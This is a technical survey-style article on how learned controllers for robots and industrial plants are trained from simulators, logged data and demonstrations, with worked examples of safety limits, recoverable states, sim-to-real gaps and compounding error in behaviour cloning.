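# Offline, imitation and model-based reinforcement learning for physical systems: data needs, safety failures and ways to check actions

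## What a learned controller is and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by acting, observing what follows and collecting a numerical reward. For physical systems, it produces controllers, which are programs that read the sensors of a robot, vehicle or industrial plant and set its motors, brakes or valves, often many times a second. Traditional control engineering derives its guarantees from a mathematical model of the machine, while reinforcement learning can start without one. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which reinforcement learning adapts easily to new situations but gives up formal guarantees. Much of the research since then has addressed how to obtain such a controller without long practice on the real machine, and how to stop or at least notice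 its wrong actions.

### The parts of a learned controller

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot, with two motors in each leg, that learns to walk back and forth under an overhead camera.

The *state* is everything about the system that bears on what happens next, such as the angles of the joints and how fast the body is turning. Sensors rarely capture all of it. The Ant's controller receives 24 numbers: eight joint angles, eight joint speeds, six readings of the torso's rotation and acceleration, and two that encode the angle between the robot's heading and the direction in which it should walk. An *action* is what the controller commands in one step, here a target position for each of the eight joints. The *dynamics* determine how the next state depends on the present state and the action. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A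 Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write them as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

where x is the state, u the action, k the number of the step, and w a disturbance such as a slipping foot. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the measured state into an action, u = π(x). The policy and the controller are the same thing.

After each step the learner receives a *reward*. The Ant's reward is the distance it has covered since the previous step, measured along the direction in which it should be walking, so a step the wrong way earns a negative number. The *return* adds up the rewards still to come, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later ones count for less:

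return = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

A policy that aims at the return can accept a poor reward now for better ones later. To do so it often relies on a *critic*, a learned estimate of the return that follows if the controller takes action u in state x and then carries on with its policy:

Q(x, u) = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … , starting from x and u ]

E stands for the average over chance events. A critic can also estimate future costs, such as time spent outside a temperature limit. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

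All of this runs in *closed loop*, meaning that each action changes the state on which the next action depends. A controller that steers slightly too far to the left must choose its next action from that off-course position, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

### Why practice on real equipment costs so much

A learner without prior knowledge begins with random actions. Even later, it has to try some actions that look worse than its current best, or it would never find better ones. On a real machine, some of those trials are dangerous. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists slow interaction, costly resets, equipment wear, delayed rewards and safety risks, and concludes that large-scale random exploration is generally impractical in the physical world.

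In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured how much time a home-built robot arm spent on failed attempts to move a cube into a tray and back again. For every attempt, they recorded the seconds, the joint travel (a stand-in for wear) and any help from a person. In the first ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds in which a policy was driving the arm. Over a later 51 minutes of robot time, the share was 27% under one rule for choosing the next attempt and 36% under another, a difference that was not statistically significant. Near the end of the first session, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it, and the scheduling program would have kept repeating that 48-second failure indefinitely. These policies had already learned from demonstrations. A learner starting from random actions will fail many more times,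 and failures can be more serious than knocking a cube out of reach.

Some controllers can still learn by practising on hardware. The Ant learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of physical experience, with two quite different algorithms. In *Physical Atari*, Sutton and Carmack (2026) report weeks of non-stop learning without a mechanical failure on a rig that works an Atari game controller and costs less than $1,000 to build. Both teams designed their machines to withstand this use. The Ant has 3D-printed parts that are quick to replace, mains power and a task that needs no resets, and every movement of the Atari rig runs on bearings to reduce wear. A humanoid needs more help because it can fall over. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a teacher system that protects the learner, detects its failures and resets it automatically. No comparable arrangement exists for a chemical reactor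 or for a truck on a public road.

### What a controller can learn from instead

Engineers usually have a good deal of domain knowledge about a machine before any learning starts, such as its equations of motion, the strength of its motors, and rules like never opening two particular valves together. Brunke and colleagues write the dynamics as a known part plus an unknown part, so only the unknown part has to be learned from data. Engineers can also build their knowledge into a simulator, where a policy can practise by trial and error without damaging the machine. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that simulation is cheap and repeatable but omits some physical effects, and that a policy that has never encountered those effects may act wrongly when they appear.

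Imitation learning trains a controller from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, collects pairs of a state and the expert's action in that state, and fits a network to them by ordinary supervised learning. The expert may be a person with a gamepad, or a trusted but slow program that solves an optimisation problem at every step, whose decisions the network then reproduces much faster. The learned policy can fail in states that the expert never demonstrated. In Telrandhe and Sharma's experiment, the policy for placing the cube worked on the first try when run on its own, then failed five times out of five in continuous operation. Every demonstration had begun with the arm in its home position, but each new attempt began wherever the last one had ended. Sending the arm home between attempts fixed the problem. This difference between the training data and the conditions of use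 is called distribution shift. In closed loop, small errors can widen it from one step to the next, which is called compounding error.

Many plants and vehicles log their own operation. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of states, actions and rewards to learn a policy without further trials on the system. Because it uses the rewards, it can favour the better recorded actions and so, in principle, outperform the operators who produced the log. It is typically weakest on actions that rarely appear in the log. The critic, which estimates the value of each action, has little or no data there to correct its errors, so it can overestimate a bad action and rank it as the best one.

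Model-based reinforcement learning uses the data to learn a model that predicts the system's dynamics, then plans with those predictions or trains a policy on trials simulated by the model. A learned model that works from camera images is often called a world model. According to Schoellig and colleagues, model-based learning typically needs fewer real samples than learning without a model, which they describe as extremely data hungry. The risk is model exploitation, where the planner chooses actions that look good only because the model predicts their effects incorrectly.

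Projects often mix these sources. *Physical AI* gives the example of HIL-SERL, which combines demonstrations with the robot's own practice, while a person intervenes less as the policy improves.

### Counting trials

*Sample efficiency* describes how few real-system trials a method needs to reach a given performance. Computing time and simulated trials should be counted separately, because they use different resources and one can change without the other. Telrandhe and Sharma cut a training run from 50 hours to 12 by storing their camera recordings as video instead of single images, but this did not reduce the number of demonstrations. Conversely, a policy trained in a simulator may use a vast number of simulated steps and no real trials. Lupu and colleagues got the Ant walking through an hour of learning on the hardware and, separately, by transferring policies from simulation. Adding the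 steps from both methods into one total would hide how many were taken on the hardware, where they wear out motors. It would also mix two kinds of evidence, since only the hardware trials include real contact, sensing and wear.

Real trials also differ in how much time and human help they need. In the arm's first session, a successful attempt took between 18 and 40 seconds, a failed one could take 48, and after some failures a person had to move the cube. Telrandhe and Sharma therefore propose counting the time, joint travel and human interventions in each attempt. A fair comparison also states how much logged and demonstration data a method uses, because a method that requires no new trials may still depend on months of past operation.

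### Three meanings of safe

The weakest of the common meanings concerns an average. The engineer assigns a cost c to each step, for instance 1 when the system is outside its limits and 0 otherwise, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

E[ c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + … ] ≤ d

where d is a budget. This is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations and give a reason: costs add up over time just as rewards do, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and proceed much as usual.

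An average says little about any single run. Suppose the budget is d = 1. One policy stays within its limits in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps outside them in the remaining run. Another policy goes outside for exactly one step in every run. Both have an average cost of 1, so both pass. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also consider a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during a run:

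P( x(k) is within its limits at every step k ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, the first policy passes and the second fails. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so a budget of d = 0.01 guarantees at least a 99% chance of a run without violations. The reverse does not hold, because the first policy meets the 99% requirement but averages 100 times as many violations as that budget allows.

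A stricter meaning requires every state and action to respect the limits:

g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 for every step k

Here g is negative or zero inside the limits and positive outside them. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One wrong release breaks the glass, even if the robot behaves well on average. An average limit becomes an every-step limit if the budget is zero, because costs that are never negative can add up to zero only if each one is zero. In practice, designs often mix the levels. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on commands, such as a motor's maximum force, are typically hard, while limits on the state may be soft, meaning that the design discourages violations without ruling them out.

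Then there is the question of when the limit applies. Training produces a series of policies π(1), π(2), …, π(n), and a claim of safety may cover only the last of them. *Safety during training* requires

π(i) satisfies the limit for every i from 1 to n

and it can go with either an average limit or an every-step one. The distinction matters most where the learning takes place on the real machine. Zhao and colleagues find that methods which promise safety only at the end can explore freely, with penalties to steer them. Methods that promise it throughout either stay inside a region that prior knowledge has shown to be safe, or start from a safe policy and extend it only as the evidence allows. Both explore less.

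Mestres and colleagues point out that most algorithms for the constrained Markov decision process do not guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning. If the first policy is safe, their own method keeps the average violation below a small margin over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ′, where δ′ is the chance of failure allowed for each update. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs behind each one. For a given δ′, the guarantee weakens as training goes on. They tested the resulting policies on a humanoid and a small drone, but the policies came straight from simulation and the implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the theory. The tests are therefore evidence about safety in use, but provide little evidence about learning safely on a real machine.

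### Within the limit and already lost

Even an every-step limit leaves a gap, and a one-line system is enough to find it. Take a vessel whose temperature ought to stay at a set point. Let x be the deviation from that point and u the command, positive for heating and negative for cooling. From one step to the next,

x(next) = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5

and the equipment suffers damage once |x| exceeds 5. Without any command, the deviation grows by 20% at each step.

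To hold the deviation where it is, the controller has to cancel that growth with u = −0.2x. Since |u| cannot exceed 0.5, this works only while |x| ≤ 2.5. Above 2.5 even full cooling falls short:

1.2x − 0.5 = x + 0.2(x − 2.5)

which is larger than x whenever x is larger than 2.5. The same holds, with the signs reversed, on the cold side. Starting from x = 3 with full cooling at every step, the deviation runs through 3.10, 3.22, 3.36, 3.54, 3.74, 3.99, 4.29 and 4.65, and reaches 5.08 at the ninth step. For eight steps a check against the damage limit finds nothing wrong, although no permitted command could have saved the vessel at any point.

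The *recoverable set* consists of the states from which some sequence of permitted actions keeps the system within every limit from then on. For the vessel, it runs from −2.5 to 2.5, half the range the damage limit allows. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call it the viability kernel in *Viability of Future Actions*, and other authors call it the maximum feasible region. Control engineers call a set control-invariant if some permitted action always keeps the state inside it, and the recoverable set is the largest such set within the limits.

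*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) works through the same effect for a car approaching an obstacle. With maximum braking of 10 m/s², a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/20 metres to stop, which is 20 metres at 20 m/s. A car travelling at that speed 15 metres from the obstacle has not hit it yet, but it will whatever the driver does.

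A state is in the recoverable set if some policy can keep the system safe from there, but the policy in use may still fail to do so. Yang and colleagues tested a planning controller that checked for collisions just a few steps ahead, and some cars that started from recoverable states crashed because it braked too late. When it checked ten steps ahead, the cars stayed safe from nearly all recoverable states. Policies trained by reinforcement learning improved similarly with training. After 10 iterations they kept the car safe from only a small region of states, and after 10,000 they did so from almost as many states as the planner.

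In the vessel example, a controller that waits until the deviation passes 3 before applying full cooling acts too late to keep it below 5. Starting from x = 1, the deviation is 2.99 after six steps, just short of the trigger, and 3.58 after seven. Full cooling then begins, but the deviation still exceeds 5 after five more steps, causing damage. A safety filter, a run-time check that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, therefore has to keep the state within 2.5, because full cooling cannot stop the deviation from growing once it passes that level. A filter that steps in only when the next state would exceed 5 acts too late to prevent the damage.

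## Training with domain knowledge: physics, simulators and rules

Engineers can calculate the vessel's safe limit of 2.5 from its equation, without running any trials. They seldom know a machine that completely, but what they do know can replace much of the trial and error. They can use it to choose the policy's measurements and actions, to supply equations that leave only a few quantities to learn, to build a simulator, or to write rules that reward the learner for avoiding hazards. Any errors or gaps in that knowledge carry over to the controller.

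### Choosing the measurements and actions

Before training begins, the engineer decides what the policy's output means. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal whose policy, like the Ant's, chooses a target position for each joint. A feedback loop in each motor then computes the torque:

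torque = P × (target − position) − D × speed

P acts like a spring's stiffness, and D damps the motion. This loop already holds a leg in place, so the policy does not have to learn to do that.

The definition of the action can also rule out some bad commands. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, limit each joint's action to the distance between its default position and its mechanical stop. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, correct any target beyond the stop once the joint gets close to it:

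new target = target − (position − soft) / (hard − soft) × (target − hard)

"Hard" is the joint's stop and "soft" is a point shortly before it. Suppose the hard limit is 1.2 radians, the soft limit is 1.0, and the policy outputs a target of 1.5. When the joint is at 1.1, the motor receives a target of 1.35. At 1.2 it receives 1.2, so the spring term no longer pushes against the stop. The correction runs both in the simulator and on the robot, so the policy learns with it in place. Such limits can also be too tight, and Seo and colleagues advise removing theirs if the robot cannot produce enough torque.

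The policy can take as input only what the real robot measures. The critic can also use information available only in simulation, because the robot does not need the critic after training. Bjelonic and colleagues give the policy 48 numbers and the critic 353, including the ground friction and which feet are touching the ground, both of which are known exactly in simulation. Engineers can also choose sensors that are easy to simulate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, point out that depth images differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do.

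### Known equations with one unknown part

Salehi and Doncieux (2023), in *Data-efficient, Explainable and Safe Box Manipulation*, studied an industrial robot whose gripper consists of two conveyor belts. The robot has to turn a box by 90 degrees and keep it balanced, without knowing how the weight is distributed inside. The laws of motion are the same for every box, so Salehi and Doncieux wrote those by hand and trained a network to estimate only the mass distribution. The controller works as follows:

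1. The robot makes a fixed series of 45 small moves. From the box's response, the network estimates the total mass M and which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain it.
2. The program computes the centre of mass and the moments of inertia I, which describe how strongly the box resists turning.
3. It samples 50 possible belt commands. An earlier calibration with a uniform box gives the forces that each command produces, and the program works out the total force F and torque τ.
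4. Newton's laws, with a correction for friction, predict where the box will be a moment later: acceleration = F / M and angular acceleration = I⁻¹τ.
5. The program scores each command on the box's angle and on how well the box stays centred between the belts. It drops commands that do worse on both, picks one of the rest at random, and repeats from step 3.

Salehi and Doncieux compared the physics-based planner with one that used a network to predict the next state without any equations. The physics-based planner needed about 90,000 recorded steps for 2,000 boxes, while the equation-free planner needed about 122,000 for a single box. Random actions were not enough to train the equation-free network, so they also trained it on recordings of successful runs by the physics-based planner.

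In simulation, each planner then handled four boxes five times each. Both always succeeded on the box that the equation-free network had trained on and on a similar one. On a box with a very different mass distribution, the physics-based planner succeeded all five times and the equation-free planner three times, even though it kept retraining during the run. The fourth box was so lopsided that no safe rotation was likely. The physics-based planner stopped after the test moves, while the equation-free planner tried to turn the box and failed every time. Stopping was easy to program because the physics-based planner's network outputs where the mass lies, a physical quantity that an engineer can write a rule about. But the physics-based planner was slower on two of the boxes, which Salehi and Doncieux attribute to the imprecise force calibration.

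On 30 more boxes, the physics-based planner succeeded 25 times. It wrongly rejected one box and unbalanced another because of poor mass estimates, and the force calibration probably caused the other three failures. All 30 boxes were safe to turn, so this test could reveal false alarms but not missed hazards, for which the only evidence is the single lopsided box. Moving the method to the real robot would also take some effort, because the network must be trained on boxes with a known mass distribution.

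### Practising in a simulator

A simulator extends the equations to the whole machine and its surroundings. To train a walking robot, a graphics processor simulates thousands of copies of it at once. They all follow the same policy for a short time, at least half a second in Rudin and colleagues' experiments. The PPO algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly to favour actions that led to higher returns, and the copies continue. Any copy that falls is restarted.

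In *domain randomisation*, the engineer gives each copy different values for quantities that are not known exactly. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies the robot's mass, centre of mass, joint friction and motor strength, as well as ground friction and gravity. It also delays the actions, adds noise to the sensor readings and pushes the robot. A policy that walks under all these conditions cannot depend on one exact friction value, and the real robot's values will hopefully lie within the simulated ranges.

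Training a policy in simulation can take hundreds of millions of steps. Rudin and colleagues tested runs of 1,500 policy updates with 49,152 to 196,608 steps each, for a total of 74 to 295 million steps, or 17 to 68 days of robot time. They trained a policy for uneven ground in under 20 minutes. *MorFiC* (2026) reports 400 million steps for each policy, which took about two hours on a laptop, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) used 350 million for a policy that walks on slopes. None of this training took place on real robots, though Rudin and colleagues used real measurements of the sensor noise and a separate network that reproduces the behaviour of the motors.

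That network matters because simulated motors usually perform better than real ones. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), simulated motors deliver whatever torque the policy commands, while real ones respond late and imprecisely, and this difference is a dominant source of error. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that randomisation alone failed on a four-legged robot in 2018 and worked only after the researchers had improved the motor model. More recently, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reported serious difficulty in moving a policy to the real robot until its simulator included a learned motor model.

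Aljalbout and colleagues use the term *reality gap* for all the differences between a simulator and the real machine. Simulators treat bodies as rigid and simplify contact, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in reality. They seldom model the battery, although a drop in voltage immediately reduces the torque the motors can produce. They also tend to omit wear, lost messages, filters hidden in the motor's firmware, and safety features such as virtual walls, which change how the real robot moves.

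Wider randomisation does not always close the gap between simulation and reality. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) loaded a 19 kg two-legged robot with 15 kg. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg almost always fell in simulated tests. One trained with loads of up to 20 kg stayed up but walked on its knees, which the researchers counted as a failure. In the real-world tests reported in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, a policy trained without randomisation performed well, while one trained with varied friction fell in some trials.

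The alternative is to measure the robot and fit the simulator to it. Bjelonic and colleagues hang the robot in the air, swing its legs for 20 to 60 seconds and record the joint positions. Then 4,096 simulated copies repeat the same commands, each with different guesses for every joint's inertia, damping, friction and position offset, and for one delay shared by the whole robot. A robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters to fit (4 × 12 + 1). A search program repeatedly adjusts the guesses towards those whose simulated joint positions best match the recording. The fitting takes 10 to 24 hours of computing.

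Policies trained in the fitted simulator walked on the real robots without further training. Bjelonic and colleagues no longer had to randomise the joint dynamics, but they still varied the ground friction because they could not measure it with the robot hanging in the air. ANYmal used 32% less total energy per metre, relative to its weight, than with earlier methods. The choice of test motions also matters. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) selects the motions that reveal the most about the unknown quantities. On a four-legged robot and a humanoid, its policies followed commands more accurately than policies trained with randomisation.

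### What goes into a cooling-plant simulator

Industrial plants differ from one another more than robots of the same model do, so engineers often have to write much of the simulator themselves. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes such a simulator for a plant that cools a large building with chilled water. Chillers remove heat from the water, pumps circulate the water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The policy chooses setpoints, such as the number of running chillers and the temperature of the water leaving them, and conventional control loops adjust the machines to match.

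For a cooling tower, the temperature of the outgoing water is

T(out) = T(in) − (T(in) − T(wet)) × (1 − exp[a × pump^b × fan^c])

where T(wet) is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in the current weather, "pump" and "fan" are speeds, and a, b and c are constants fitted to data from a real plant, with a negative. Faster pumps and fans bring the water closer to T(wet) but never below it.

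A nearly correct equation can still mislead a policy. A pump's flow is proportional to its speed, and its power to the cube of its speed, so two pumps at half speed should move as much water as one at full speed with a quarter of the power. The plant data showed that the flow weakens when more pumps than chillers are running, so Chervonyi and colleagues added a term for this. Without it, a policy could have learned to switch on extra pumps to save power, but the real plant would have saved less than the model predicted.

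Chervonyi and colleagues left out heat losses in the chillers and the pressure drop across them, and reduced each pipe to a simple curve. The simulator correctly reproduced the load above which two chillers use less energy than one. However, they did not test a policy from it on a real plant, and they describe their checks as incomplete. (Trials on live chiller plants come later, with testing and deployment.) The simulator is also slow, taking about ten seconds to compute each five-minute step. A single copy would need about 23 years to run the 74 million steps at the lower end of Rudin and colleagues' range.

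### Safety rules as rewards

Engineers can also state hazards directly. Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, write them in first-order logic, a formal language with expressions such as "and", "or" and "for every". A robot that must keep a distance b from all hazards gets the rule

for every hazard i: distance to hazard i ≥ b

Rules can include alternatives, for example that a car must either stay away from a traffic light or drive slowly. During training, the policy chooses an action and a learned network predicts the next state. The program then checks the rule in that predicted state and adds the result to the task reward:

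reward = task reward + (1 if the rule holds, otherwise 0)

The learner can therefore get feedback about a hazard from the prediction, if the prediction is right. A later section covers errors in learned models.

Barez and colleagues tested System III on three simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of tasks with fixed and moving hazards. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.95 for satisfying the rules and 0.75 for return. Plain PPO scored 1.0 for return but only 0.16 for the rules. TRPO-Lagrangian, a stronger competitor that adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns, scored 0.83 for the rules and 0.61 for return.

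Two details weaken the comparison. Barez and colleagues state that they ignored Safety Gym's own reward and used only the rule reward, so the methods did not learn from the same signal. The published figures for PPO-Lagrangian are also inconsistent. In the summary they are 0.83 for the rules and 0.15 for return, but the results for the individual robots average 0.65 and 0.53.

Even with perfect predictions, a rule of this kind does not guarantee that the policy will obey it. If a shortcut through a hazard breaks the rule for three steps but gains five points of task reward, more than the total penalty, the policy does best by taking it. In Brunke and colleagues' terms, the rule is only a soft limit. Bjelonic and colleagues' joint-limit correction is stricter because it removes torque towards the joint's stop regardless of the reward, although momentum can still carry the joint into the stop.

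### When the knowledge is wrong or incomplete

*A hazard that nobody listed* triggers no warning. Salehi and Doncieux assume that the contents of a box do not shift. A box with a loose bottle inside could pass the check at the start and lose its balance halfway through the turn. The robot would then have an accident or a near miss without breaking any written rule. A badly written rule can have the same effect. In one place, *System III* prints the rule for its example grid with the inequality reversed, which would reward the robot for staying close to the unsafe squares. Engineers can watch test runs for trouble that the rules do not cover, add the missing hazard to the rules or the simulator, and train again. A filter that blocks actions at run time does not help if it uses the same incomplete list.

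More data may not correct a model that uses the wrong equation. Dai and colleagues adjusted a simulator's mass and friction until it matched recordings of their robot on a slippery floor in a second simulator. The fit gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25, and the policy trained with it failed in every test. On a real floor, the true value would not be known in advance, and the signs of a wrong equation would be a fitted value that looks physically implausible or prediction errors that do not shrink with more data. According to Schoellig and colleagues, even methods that estimate their own uncertainty become overconfident if they start from the wrong form of equation.

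One remedy is to keep the equations and train a network to predict the difference between their results and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues cite examples for fast drones and soft robot arms. Dai and colleagues instead trained a full model of the dynamics, first in simulation and then with about 30 minutes of real data for each condition. After the policy was trained further in that model, the real robot succeeded in four of five trials with the heavy load and in all five on an oiled surface. The original policy had failed in all ten.

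*A flaw in the simulator* can raise a policy's score. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may perform very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and rare special cases, and that running it on the real machine can be dangerous. A large difference between the return in simulation and the return in reality is a sign of this problem. An easier test, possible before any real trials, is to run the policy in a second simulator that makes different approximations, as Dai and colleagues did. Randomising the simulator's parameters also helps, because a policy that exploits one exact value will fail in most of the randomised versions.

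Other gaps appear only on the hardware. *HuMBLE* (2026), which presents a method for training humanoids from human motion, reports that one robot's ankles were too stiff when it first ran the final policy, and adds rough ground to the simulator to correct this. Seo and colleagues treat such repairs as part of a normal cycle of training, testing on the robot and correcting the simulator. They cut the training time for a walking humanoid to 15 minutes so that engineers can repeat the cycle more often.

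*A reward that omits something important* produces a policy that scores well and behaves badly. Chervonyi and colleagues built a deliberately simple example. Their reward depends only on the power W, in kilowatts:

reward = 1 / (W/1000 + 1)

The reward is 1 at zero power and 0.5 at 1,000 kW. Without other requirements, the best policy is to run no chillers, so the building gets no cooling from them. The reward curve looks perfect because this policy maximizes the reward as written, and the fault becomes visible only when someone checks the water temperature. In a harder version of the task, the run ended if the water temperature left its permitted range or if the policy chose zero or three chillers. Only one of the three learning algorithms tested then found the best policy.

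Omissions from the reward are harder to spot when the damage builds up slowly. A walking robot can brake by stamping its feet, which wears out the gears without making it fall. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore penalise the speed of each foot as it lands. Every added penalty needs a weight, and large penalties early in training can stop the robot from learning to walk. They therefore phase in the penalties for energy use and hard landings gradually. Their complete reward has four terms: following the commanded speed, energy use, collisions and foot impact. Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten terms because long lists are difficult to tune, whereas earlier humanoid rewards often had more than twenty.

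## Training from demonstrations

An expert can often show how to do a task that nobody can fully describe in a reward function. A driver who slows down for a cyclist considers many things that an engineer might forget to list. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy such behaviour from recordings, so it needs neither a reward function nor a simulator. However, any gaps in the recordings carry over to the policy.

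### Behaviour cloning and its two errors

Behaviour cloning goes back to the 1980s. A University of Washington lecture gives the early example of ALVINN, a three-layer network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 × 32 pixels. The networks have grown, but the principle is the same. With N recorded pairs of a state x and the expert's action u, training adjusts the weights θ of a network π to minimise

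loss(θ) = (1/N) × the sum over all pairs of ‖π(x) − u‖²

The engineer then computes the same loss on demonstrations held back from training (the *validation loss*) before running the policy on the machine.

Validation loss measures the *error on the expert's states*, which is the average difference between the clone's action and the expert's in the states that the expert visited. The final run measures the *execution error*, which is how much worse the clone performs than the expert when the clone makes every decision. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the gap between the two errors to distribution shift.

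The vessel from the first section shows how large the gap can be. Its temperature deviation follows x(next) = 1.2x + u, and no permitted command can save it once the deviation passes 2.5. Suppose the expert uses u = −0.7x, which halves the deviation at every step, and all the demonstrations stay within |x| ≤ 0.02. A clone has instead learned u = −0.15x. On the expert's states, it errs by

|−0.15x + 0.7x| = 0.55|x| ≤ 0.011

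which is about 2% of the largest permitted command. But with the clone in charge,

x(next) = 1.2x − 0.15x = 1.05x

so the deviation grows by 5% at each step. Starting from 0.02, it is only 0.05 after 20 steps and 0.23 after 50. It passes 2.5 after 99 steps and the damage limit of 5 after 111. A test run of 20 steps would probably not have alarmed anyone.

The error of 0.011 looks small because the expert's commands on this data are also small, at most 0.014. The clone's error is 79% of the expert's command. An engineer who checked the relative error would notice this, but the average loss could easily hide it in a data set that also contains large movements.

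### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result on compounding error. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. After its first wrong action, the clone may be in a state unlike any in the data and may pay the full cost for the rest of the run. A mistake at the first step can therefore cost T, one at the second step T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives roughly εT²/2, and the usual statement of the bound is

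cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

With ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10 for a task of 100 steps and at most 40 for one of 200. A clone does better than these limits on tasks where a mistake is easy to undo.

The DAgger algorithm, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, collects data in the states that the learner reaches. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), each round works as follows:

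1. The machine runs under a mixture of the expert π* and the current clone π̂, with the expert's share β:

π = β π* + (1 − β) π̂

2. The expert labels every state in that run with the action it would have taken there.
3. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains the clone again.

The extra cost can then grow in proportion to T instead of T². In tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

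For the vessel, a single label can change the clone substantially. If the deviation drifts to 0.4 under the clone's control, the clone's command is −0.06 and the expert's is −0.28. The squared error at that point is 400 times the largest in the original data, so the next round of training will correct the clone's slope.

The drawback is that a half-trained policy must control the machine at least part of the time, and someone must stop it before it leaves the recoverable set. The expert must also be available throughout training. This is easy if the expert is a slow optimisation program. A human expert has to say what command they would give while someone or something else is controlling the machine, which is harder than doing the task.

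### Exponential growth in a stable system

The classical result treats each action as either right or wrong. That suits a game controller with a few buttons, but a learned steering angle or motor torque almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can approximate a simple function to within 1/n from n samples and still be "wrong" with probability 1, which makes the bound uninformative. For continuous actions, the size of the errors matters, as does whether the closed loop amplifies them.

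The vessel amplifies errors because its temperature runs away without control. One might expect no such trouble in a machine that settles down by itself, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can fail badly there too. They make these assumptions:

- The dynamics and the expert are smooth, and neither involves chance.
- The system is *exponentially stable*, both when left alone and under the expert's control. The effect of a disturbance t steps ago is at most C × ρᵗ times its original size, with ρ below 1.
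- The learner has only the demonstrations. It does not know the dynamics and cannot try anything out or question the expert.
- The learned policy is smooth and depends only on the current state. If it adds random noise to its actions, the noise is the same in every state.

Under these conditions, there are tasks for which

execution error ≥ constant × 1.05ᵀ × (error on the expert's states)

until the execution error reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The result holds for every way of learning from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

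The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite reactions elsewhere. Each has a state with two parts, p and q, and two commands, u and v. With one parameter of the construction set to 0.4, they are:

System A: p(next) = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, and q(next) = −0.6p + 0.2q + v

System B: p(next) = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, and q(next) = 0.2q + v

Without commands, both A and B settle to zero. The expert for A uses u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p, while the expert for B uses u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. Each expert brings p to zero in one step.

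Now suppose the demonstrations start at p = 0. Both experts then use u = −0.6q and v = 0, p stays at zero, and q shrinks to a fifth at each step. The recordings from A and B are identical, so they teach the learner to respond to q with −0.6q but contain no information about how to respond to p. Call that missing response a, so the clone uses u = ap − 0.6q. The result is

p(next) = (1.4 + a)p in system A, and p(next) = (−0.9 + a)p in system B

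For p to shrink, its multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. The two multipliers differ by 2.3 whatever the value of a, so at least one is outside that range. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes p grow by 15% per step in both systems. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but would not imitate the expert. In system A, p settles by itself only because q feeds back into it, and the command −0.6q cancels that feedback.

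To push p away from zero, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of states in which the expert follows a complicated curve that no finite number of demonstrations determines exactly. The remaining error there moves p slightly, and p then starts to grow. More demonstrations reduce this first error but still do not show the right response to p. At 1.05 per step, a 300-step task amplifies the error more than two million times, so offsetting the growth with demonstrations of the same kind would take a very large number of them.

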